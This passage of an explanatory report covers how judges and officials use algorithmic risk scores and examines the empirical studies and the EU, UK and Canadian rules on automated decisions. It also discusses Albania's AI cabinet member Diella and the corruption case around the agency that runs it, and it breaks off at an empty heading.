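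Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The recommendations therefore widened the racial gap in lenient bail among defendants with identical scores.

A small example shows why the override rates alone can't establish this. A tool recommends release for 100 defendants in group A and 100 in group B, all with the same score. The judge overrides it and jails 10 people in group A and 20 in group B. Whether the tool has made her court more or less equal depends on what she would have done without it, and the table gives two possibilities.

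| | Released in group A | Released in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Without it, if she was harsh on group B | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Without it, if she treated the groups almost alike | 70 | 65 | 5 |

Suppose a judge overrides a risk tool's lenient recommendations twice as often for group B as for group A. If she was already harsher on group B before she had the tool, it could still have halved the gap in release rates between the groups. If she had treated the groups almost alike, it could have doubled the gap, because she accepted more of the lenient recommendations for group A. In both cases, she releases more people from both groups than before. Albright's result resembles the second case.

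The extra ten overrides don't prove prejudice either. The judge may have had better reasons for overriding the score in group B, such as more defendants who had threatened a witness, which the score leaves out. Because of selective labels, we can't check how many of the 30 people she jailed would have caused trouble. Comparing the people she released helps only a little, because averages can mislead. If 10% of the released defendants in group A missed court and only 5% of those in group B did, that might suggest she held group B to a stricter standard. But we can learn little from these averages about the borderline defendants, whose release depends on the standard.

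### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges deciding on bail mainly have to predict behaviour. At sentencing they may also consider how much the offender is to blame, which makes it harder to say when overriding a risk score is a mistake.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluated Virginia's use of risk scores in felony sentencing. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But the paper's 2019 version found no robust evidence that these changes in sentencing reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The number of people behind bars did not fall either, although the state had told judges that the scores were meant to reduce it.

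Part of the explanation is that judges departed from the advice systematically, in ways that suggest they had other aims. The clearest example is age. Young people reoffend more often, so their youth raises their risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If a judge gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests, her decision may be fairer even if it rests on a worse prediction, though it would look like an error if measured only by reoffending.

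The discretion that lets judges show mercy to the young also leaves room for worse motives. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), an abstract of a talk by Stevenson, reports racial disparities both in the Virginia score and in how judges applied it. Removing their discretion would have addressed only the disparities in how they applied the score, and would also have ended their mercy to the young.

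### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The most direct way to find out what judges would do without a tool is to withhold it in randomly chosen cases, as researchers did with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores defendants using their age and criminal history, but not their race or gender. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other considerations, including the county's tolerance of risk, and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit.

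Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |

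The tool computed a recommendation in every case, whether or not the judge saw it. When the judge didn't see the recommendation, the decision still matched it 70% of the time. Seeing it raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points. A court that reported only a 75% agreement rate would greatly exaggerate the tool's influence.

Seeing the tool's recommendations changed which defendants the judge gave cash bail much more than how many. When the tool recommended cash bail, she imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the tool recommended release, her use of cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes offset each other, so the overall share of defendants who got cash bail barely moved.

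Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving the judge risk scores did not significantly change how often the judge correctly distinguished people who would misbehave from those who wouldn't, either overall or among white and non-white defendants separately. In an earlier analysis of the trial, Imai and co-authors (2023) also found little effect on racial differences, though they suggested that the tool might have widened an existing difference between men and women. The data are interim and come from a single county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

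They also found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, also made the classifications worse. That result appeared in 2024, and language models have improved a lot since, so it is weak evidence of what a current one would do with the same files.

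### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges between 2016 and 2020 in a mid-Atlantic city that assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

The study compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it by extending the trend from strict to lenient judges to the point where everyone goes free. Comparing at equal release rates separates a judge who is merely more lenient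 than the score's designers from one who is worse at telling which defendants are risky.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the score. On average their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct, or about 15% more than the usual level. An estimated 69% would have done better picking people by lottery, though the true share could be anywhere from well under half to nearly all. The researchers also estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the city had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have done either, well below the rate among those they released. The 9% is rough because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would shift it by several points.

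The remaining 10% of judges beat the score. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the score used. But they seem to have used the other information on the page differently, including the defendant's race, address and charges. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

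The less accurate judges also became much more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which the defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Judges who had been police officers were less likely to be among the accurate ones, but experience, race and political party made no detectable difference.

About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the score would have, comparing white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to be fairer. This is evidence against the idea that discretion itself introduces prejudice. A judge who considers a defendant's drug problem rather than race can be both more accurate and fairer than the score, but one who gives weight to race can undo any neutrality the score had.

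### Why the two studies disagree

The tool did worse than the judge in Dane County, while the score did better than nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Differences between the tools and judges could explain these results. But the studies also measured different things, so both findings could be true even of the same court.

Suppose that ten of 100 defendants would miss court if released. The judge sets bail for 25 people and catches five of the ten. She makes 25 errors, 20 about people who would have come back and five about people who wouldn't. The tool recommends bail for 36 people and catches eight, so it makes 28 plus two errors, or 30, and looks worse than the judge. If the tool is limited to its 25 highest scores, and these include six of the ten, it makes 19 plus four errors, or 23, and looks better than the judge. The tool was slightly better than the judge at ranking people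 by risk, but its original cut-off was too harsh.

Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool at its official cut-off, which recommended cash bail for over a third of defendants. Angelova and colleagues tested only the score's ranking of defendants, by setting the cut-off to match each judge's own release rate. A county that wanted the better ranking without the extra jailing could keep the score and change the cut-off. It would also have to decide whether a missed hearing is as bad as a person jailed unnecessarily, since a simple count of errors weights them equally.

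### When people follow advice that suits them

Court records show which defendants' risk scores a judge overrode, but seldom why. Experiments can reveal more about the reason, because researchers can change one fact about a person and keep the rest of the file the same. Some experiments have looked for *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and overriding it when it does not.

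Public-administration researchers tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence in the file. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and told others that a human expert had. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign of automation bias, since participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert.

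The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. This suggests that the prejudice lay in the people taking the advice, and that it would have affected their response to a colleague's memo just as much.

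The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran the experiment shortly after the benefits affair had become a national scandal, and suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier effect may also have been partly a fluke, or civil servants may differ from the other participants. One experiment after the scandal isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

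Automation bias did not appear in an experiment about teachers, but it may still appear in an office with quotas and supervisors. In June 2017, US immigration authorities changed their detention tool so that it no longer recommended releasing anyone. Recommendations to detain became much more common, yet officers became only slightly more likely to override them. They may have trusted the tool, or they may have read the change as an order. In child welfare, by contrast, some research suggests that workers' overrides reduced racial disparities and improved accuracy.

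### A score with no judge

If a county let the score decide every case, nobody could follow it selectively. Bias could still come from the records.

Two hypothetical districts, North and South, each have 1,000 released defendants, 200 of whom buy illegal drugs before trial. The police patrol North lightly and catch 50 of the 200, and they patrol South heavily and catch 100. The records therefore show new arrests for 5% of defendants from North and 10% from South. A risk score trained on these records will rate people from South as twice as risky. A judge who uses a cut-off of 8% will jail everyone from South and release everyone from North, although both groups bought drugs at the same rate.

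Deleting the address doesn't solve this, because past arrests carry the difference into the score. A man from South is twice as likely to be arrested each time he buys drugs, so he builds up a longer record than a man from North with the same habits. If the police treat Black and white residents differently, a score can inherit racial bias in the same way, even without a field for race. One critic quoted by Government Technology says that African Americans are in some cases arrested six times more often than white Americans for similar crimes. That ratio will vary with the place and the offence, but even a much smaller one would affect the records.

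The usual test of accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. If the designers check the score against another year's arrests, they will find arrest rates of 5% in North and 10% in South, as predicted. To see the error, they would need to know about the offences the police missed.

Missed court dates are less exposed to this distortion because courts record them wherever the defendant lives. The mid-Atlantic study counted new arrests as misconduct, so biased policing could have made the score look better than it was and the judges look worse by comparison. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with missed court dates alone. Biased policing therefore probably explains little of the judges' poor performance.

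Even with good records, people disagree about what an unbiased score would be. Suppose that 20% of group A and 40% of group B would commit a new offence, with 200 people in each group. In both groups, half of those labelled "high risk" offend, and so do 10% of those labelled "low risk", so the label means the same thing for everyone. These rates require 50 people in group A and 150 in group B to be labelled high risk. That includes 25 of the 160 harmless people in group A (16%) and 75 of the 120 in group B (63%), so a harmless person in group B is four times as likely to get the wrong label.

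The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to get a high score from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. When the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a score generally can't meet both standards. A county has to choose between them, and replacing the judge with a tool only passes that choice to the tool's designers.

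The argument that advisory systems reproduce human bias is therefore strongest when it is about biased records, but it then applies just as much to a system that decides alone. The evidence about the people who use the advice is mixed. Kentucky judges widened the racial gap by accepting lenient recommendations unequally, advice made no clear difference to racial disparities in Dane County, and a minority of the mid-Atlantic judges were both fairer and more accurate than their score. Kleinberg and co-authors' simulation suggests that a good score could reduce disparities if judges followed it, but none of these studies has shown this happening in a court. *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so both the harm and the good they have done are limited.

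## The SCHUFA ruling: when advice counts as a decision

In American law, a judge who receives a risk score still makes the bail decision, however closely she follows the score. EU law can treat the score itself as a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that a credit score can count as one even before a bank acts on it. The ruling interprets one article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which applies to tax offices and benefit agencies as well as banks.

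### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to a French law of 1978 that limited the state. It barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. Article 22 of the GDPR now gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of automated decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

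Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person state their view, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. An organisation may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

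Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which require the human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, so Article 22 still applies if an official clicks "approve" 200 times a day without reading the files. The guidelines didn't settle the harder case in which one organisation calculates a score and someone at another organisation decides what to do with it.

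### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

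The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU said there would be a gap in legal protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score, but it would not have owed her an explanation of an automated decision because it would not have made one. The lender might have owed her an explanation but generally would not have had the information to give it. The court also saw a risk that companies would use this gap to get around Article 22.

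They reached their answer by checking the conditions for applying Article 22 in turn:

- *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The judges read this broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability.
- *It must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, so the judges treated this condition as met.
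- *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role and affected OQ significantly.

The judges considered whether the scoring was automated, not whether the refusal of the loan was. SCHUFA's calculation would be just as automated if a loan officer read OQ's entire file. Her judgment instead affects how strongly the bank draws on the score. If she often lends to people with low scores, the score no longer determines the outcome and Article 22 probably doesn't cover it. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another.

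Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The CJEU set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and the rate at which banks refuse people with low scores is an imperfect measure of how much the score influences them. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 such applicants. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them anyway after reading their payslips, the score changed about 7 outcomes, but if they would have refused only 20, it changed about 77. The Wisconsin trial had the same problem, since the judge often agreed with recommendations she hadn't seen.

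The judgment doesn't require anyone to make this comparison, and SCHUFA could fairly object to that. But only the bank could make it, so OQ could not have proved her case if she had been required to.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA's scoring was lawful only if one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law authorised it. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but did not mention their production.

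### From a bank to a public authority

*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, observes that automated decisions have spread from finance and employment to local government. Article 22 makes no general distinction between public and private bodies, so the court's reasoning should also apply to an authority that buys scores from a contractor and almost always follows them. Otherwise, a person refused a benefit would face the same gap as OQ, because the official couldn't explain the score and the contractor wouldn't have to.

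The ruling applies less clearly when an authority builds its own model. The Dutch tax authority both calculated the risk scores and acted on them, so parents had only one organisation to ask, which weakens the argument about a gap in protection. The ruling might still apply, because its broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on who calculates the score.

A court would also have to decide whether the score affected the person seriously enough. In the Netherlands, a family's payments stopped as soon as the model selected them, which seems serious enough. If a score only moves a tax return to the top of an auditor's pile, and the auditor finds nothing wrong, the taxpayer may never notice. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle whether that effect is serious enough, even if the model selects the same people every year.

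Public authorities will usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, since their powers, such as taxation, rarely rest on a contract or consent. The GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. The CJEU held that an authorising law must provide at least human intervention and a chance to respond and challenge the decision, along with measures against errors and discrimination. This applies even though Article 22 spells out the right to human intervention only for contracts and consent. A scheme like Robodebt in the EU would therefore have needed a valid statute and an official whom recipients could ask to look at their payslips.

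The ruling wouldn't directly govern a bail score, because the GDPR doesn't cover the work of police and criminal courts. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for them.

### The right to an explanation

The CJEU returned to credit scores in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She failed it despite having a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

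The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its ruling about this right, explains that the information must let the person understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. A page of formulas wouldn't be enough, but the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

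Suppose the company tells a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years. If she has lived there for ten, she learns that the company's records are wrong. This kind of explanation helps less when the data are correct but the weights are unfair, because she would need to know how the system treats other people.

Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

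Such an explanation would have helped the Dutch parents who couldn't find out what they had done wrong. But the right to one depends mainly on whether the decision counts as automated. If officials have real discretion and use it, the decision may fall outside Article 22, and a parent may have a weaker claim to learn how the score influenced the officials. She would then have to rely on national rules that require officials to give reasons.

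### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The draft would have stated when organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording could matter because the SCHUFA judgment read the existing right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

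The member states' governments did not accept the rewrite. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the compromise text of April 2026, says that the text keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The text also clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make automation easier for banks and phone companies but change little for a benefits office acting under a statute.

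The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. For now, Article 22 applies in its original form.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

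Article 22 depends on whether a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act goes further by setting out what the human overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to do. High-risk systems include many that governments use for benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A system can be high-risk even if it only advises. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, but not those that profile people.

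Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system recommends decisions. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

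Being aware of automation bias may not help much. The tax official with 200 recommended freezes a day could understand the problem well and still be too rushed to act on what she knows. The Act sets no maximum caseload, although an agency that gives her too little time arguably denies her the necessary "support".

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The two checkers will probably be looking at the same blurred photograph, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, which makes the second check less useful. If each checker misses one false match in ten, both will miss one in 100 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they always miss the same ones.

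The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the areas where a false match could most easily lead to an arrest or deportation.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 (the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), but the EU negotiated the AI part of the Digital Omnibus separately so that it could postpone them in time. Parliament and the governments reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and it was adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law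 Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first covers uses such as benefits and policing, and the second covers AI in regulated products.

### Britain and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The safeguards must let people learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

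A British agency therefore no longer has to fit an automated decision into one of the old exceptions, though it still needs the legal power to make it. The safeguards mostly help people who object after the decision, and Robodebt had the same weakness.

British law now defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain had left the CJEU's jurisdiction.

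Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, avoids much of the argument over whether advice counts as a decision because it covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them. Before putting a system into use, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects are. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision.

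It makes sense to require more human involvement when a system has more impact, but the department assesses its own system and may have reasons to prefer a low impact level. Requiring a human to make the final decision at the higher levels also doesn't guarantee that she will disagree with the system when she should.

The rules differ most when a person signs every decision but rarely departs from the advice. Suppose a disability office buys a risk score from a contractor, and its official refuses 97 of every 100 applicants the software marks as ineligible.

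| Rule | Does her signature make the score mere advice? | What the office would need |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, if the score determines almost every outcome | A law that authorises the scoring and protects applicants |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The duties don't depend on this if the system is high-risk | From December 2027, a system designed for oversight and trained staff with authority to overrule it |
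| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Only if her involvement is meaningful | If it isn't, a basis that meets the stricter rules for health data |
| Canada's directive | The directive covers advice too | A published impact assessment and, at the higher levels, a final decision by a person |

### Can people do what the rules ask?

All these rules rely on a person to help prevent or correct the machine's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines whether people can do this. It reviews 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

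Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people often can't do what the policies require. They struggle to judge how accurate a prediction is, and they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Telling officials that they may disagree doesn't enable them to disagree at the right times. The later studies of American judges partly support him, because most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the risk score. A minority did better, so good oversight is possible, but policymakers can't assume that they will get those judges.

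His other objection is that oversight rules can make matters worse. An agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have thought too unreliable, because it assumes a human will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the recommendation, though she had no say in buying the software or setting her caseload. The same objection applies to military rules that call for human judgment over the use of force.

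Green proposes moving the main check earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For Robodebt, reviewers would have had to ask why a yearly income figure was adequate proof of a fortnightly debt.

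The best reply to Green is that he shows only that badly designed oversight fails. Few of the officials in these studies had much time, training or feedback, and an agency can change all three. It can also test whether the oversight works. The tax office, for example, could slip 50 recommendations that it knows to be wrong into a month's cases and count how many the official rejects. If she catches 45, the arrangement works fairly well for errors of that kind. If she catches ten, the office can halve her caseload and try again, or stop using the software. The Wisconsin trial shows that a court can even compare decisions made with and without the advice.

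In such tests, the office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and the results won't show whether the model picks the wrong people for review. Testing and smaller caseloads also cost money, which may wipe out the savings that made the software attractive.

Green could accept most of this reply, because his proposal already allows human oversight that is supported by evidence. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when there is no evidence yet. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency has some. His critics can answer that the existing process may be worse, and that an agency can hardly learn how well people oversee a system without trying it. A small trial in which the recommendations don't affect real cases would meet both concerns, at least for a tax office that can wait a few months for its software.

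## AI in the cabinet: Albania's Diella and the Emirates' advisory member

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella, from the Albanian word for sun, as a member of his new cabinet. He put it in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. Three months earlier the United Arab Emirates had announced that a national AI system would join its cabinet as an adviser. These titles are a poor guide to what the systems can do. Albania's decrees gave Diella no power to award a contract, and a system that advises every minister could have a good deal of practical influence without a vote.

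### A minister created by decree

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. AKSHI, the national information-society agency, runs Diella and reports directly to the prime minister. According to Kosmo, an Austrian news site, Microsoft and OpenAI helped develop it, and it gained an animated face some months later.

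Rama promised his Socialist Party on 11 September that Diella would help to make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

He had reason to start with procurement. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that Albania had prosecuted 30 former senior officials for corruption and convicted ten officials. An official can steer a road contract to a friend's firm without tampering with the bids, either by writing a specification that only that firm meets, such as owning 12 lorries of a certain type, or by disqualifying a rival over a missing certificate. Software that drafted specifications from standard requirements and fetched the certificates itself would make both tricks harder.

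Rama promised much more than the legal documents provided. Radio Nacional (2026) describes two presidential decrees, no. 331 of 12 September, which appointed Rama prime minister, and no. 333 of 15 September, which appointed his cabinet. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence called Diella. A decree normally gives a minister an office, but these gave Rama an extra responsibility instead, so any formal authority that came with Diella was his from the start.

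Rama joked that Diella had no cousins to favour. At a conference in Berlin that October, he said, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father," according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Such loyalty might worry a company bidding against a firm close to the government.

### Plans for tenders, work on certificates

The government's plans for Diella leave some doubt about who would decide a tender. Mondaq's *Albania Makes History With AI Cabinet Member* (2025) lists four tasks for Diella: helping to draft the terms of reference, specifying who may bid, setting price limits, and checking that the submitted documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review each recommendation before it became official, so on this account Diella's role would be advisory.

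Rama described something more ambitious at a press conference in the first half of 2026, according to a transcript published by the Albanian Council of Ministers. The software would collect companies' data from more than 40 public registries, so that no official could alter their paperwork. It would also take over drafting specifications, calculating the maximum price and evaluating bids. Anyone who objected could have the whole process reviewed manually. He didn't say whether an official would approve each evaluation first. If nobody did, a company that didn't notice an error in the evaluation would lose the contract, much as an Australian who ignored a Robodebt letter owed the money. Companies are better placed to object than people on benefits, but a small builder may not have a lawyer.

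At the same press conference, Rama made clear that the government had not yet built this system. Experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had reviewed them without objection, and the government was ready to start building it. Ben Green argues that an agency should justify a system before adopting it, but Albania announced the minister before writing the specifications.

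The government has documented Diella's work on e-Albania. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes the Council of Ministers' website, which listed 972,000 interactions up to September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a November 2026 video message that put the totals at more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents. The message also presented a new version that takes requests in ordinary language and opens the right service, with about 20,000 interactions a day.

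These are the government's own figures, and none of them concerns a tender. An interaction may be a single question about a birth certificate, so three million interactions show that people use the assistant but don't show that it can recognise a rigged bid. The same message, which came 14 months after Rama's promise, described procurement as a task to which Diella would contribute. That day, the public broadcaster reported that a second procurement assistant, called Gjoni, would arrive soon (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

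Rama said that 23.5% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, against an EU average of 32.3%, and that the average Albanian tender attracted 3.7 bidders, against 3.2 in the EU. The AI procurement system didn't exist yet, so it can't have produced these results. Rama credited savings to the Central Purchasing Operator, a specialised body that has taken over tenders from the ministries. The number of bidders is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because a criminal group can enter three of its own companies in the same tender.

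Brojka warns that a model trained on corrupt awards would keep favouring the same companies. Suppose a firm won 60 of the last 100 road contracts, 40 of them through rigged specifications. A model trained to recognise winning bids would learn to prefer firms like it, even if the model's engineers were all honest. The next award could look cleaner than the old ones because the records would show that the software had applied one formula to everyone. The risk is smaller if the software only applies written rules, such as choosing the cheapest bid that meets the specification, but then the people who write the rules and specifications have most of the influence.

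### The prosecution of AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. Kosmo reports allegations that they steered contracts to companies close to them and that intimidation drove competitors away. Rama rejected calls to resign, replying that AKSHI had saved citizens more than €600 million and 7,000 years of queuing.

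According to *OCCRP*, an Albanian news report on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, prosecutors accuse the two women of breaking procurement rules and collaborating with a criminal organisation. Prosecutors also accuse two owners of technology companies, and claim that the bribes included wine boxes filled with cash. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. At the time of the investigation no court had convicted anyone, and Diella's development was not among the tenders that prosecutors suspect.

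The case shows how much the promise of clean tenders depends on the agency that maintains the software, though it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella. Someone who can change the price formula or edit a registry entry could favour a firm without bribing an evaluator, and the result would look automatic. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government quoted in the same report, says the main question is who controls the data and guarantees its integrity.

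Rama's plan for manual review would do little for bidders who are too afraid to request it, and the case includes an abduction that could deter them. In August 2025 a group of men, using a car with a police siren, abducted a technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He later said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect that the group profiting from the tenders organised the abduction.

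By the time of the press conference, Rama was splitting the government's technology work between AKSHI and Albanian Digital Solutions, a new state-owned company that would pay specialists more than any private firm. Better engineers may build a better system, but the government would still own the company, so the change doesn't by itself give bidders an independent body that can inspect the software.

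### The actor's lawsuit

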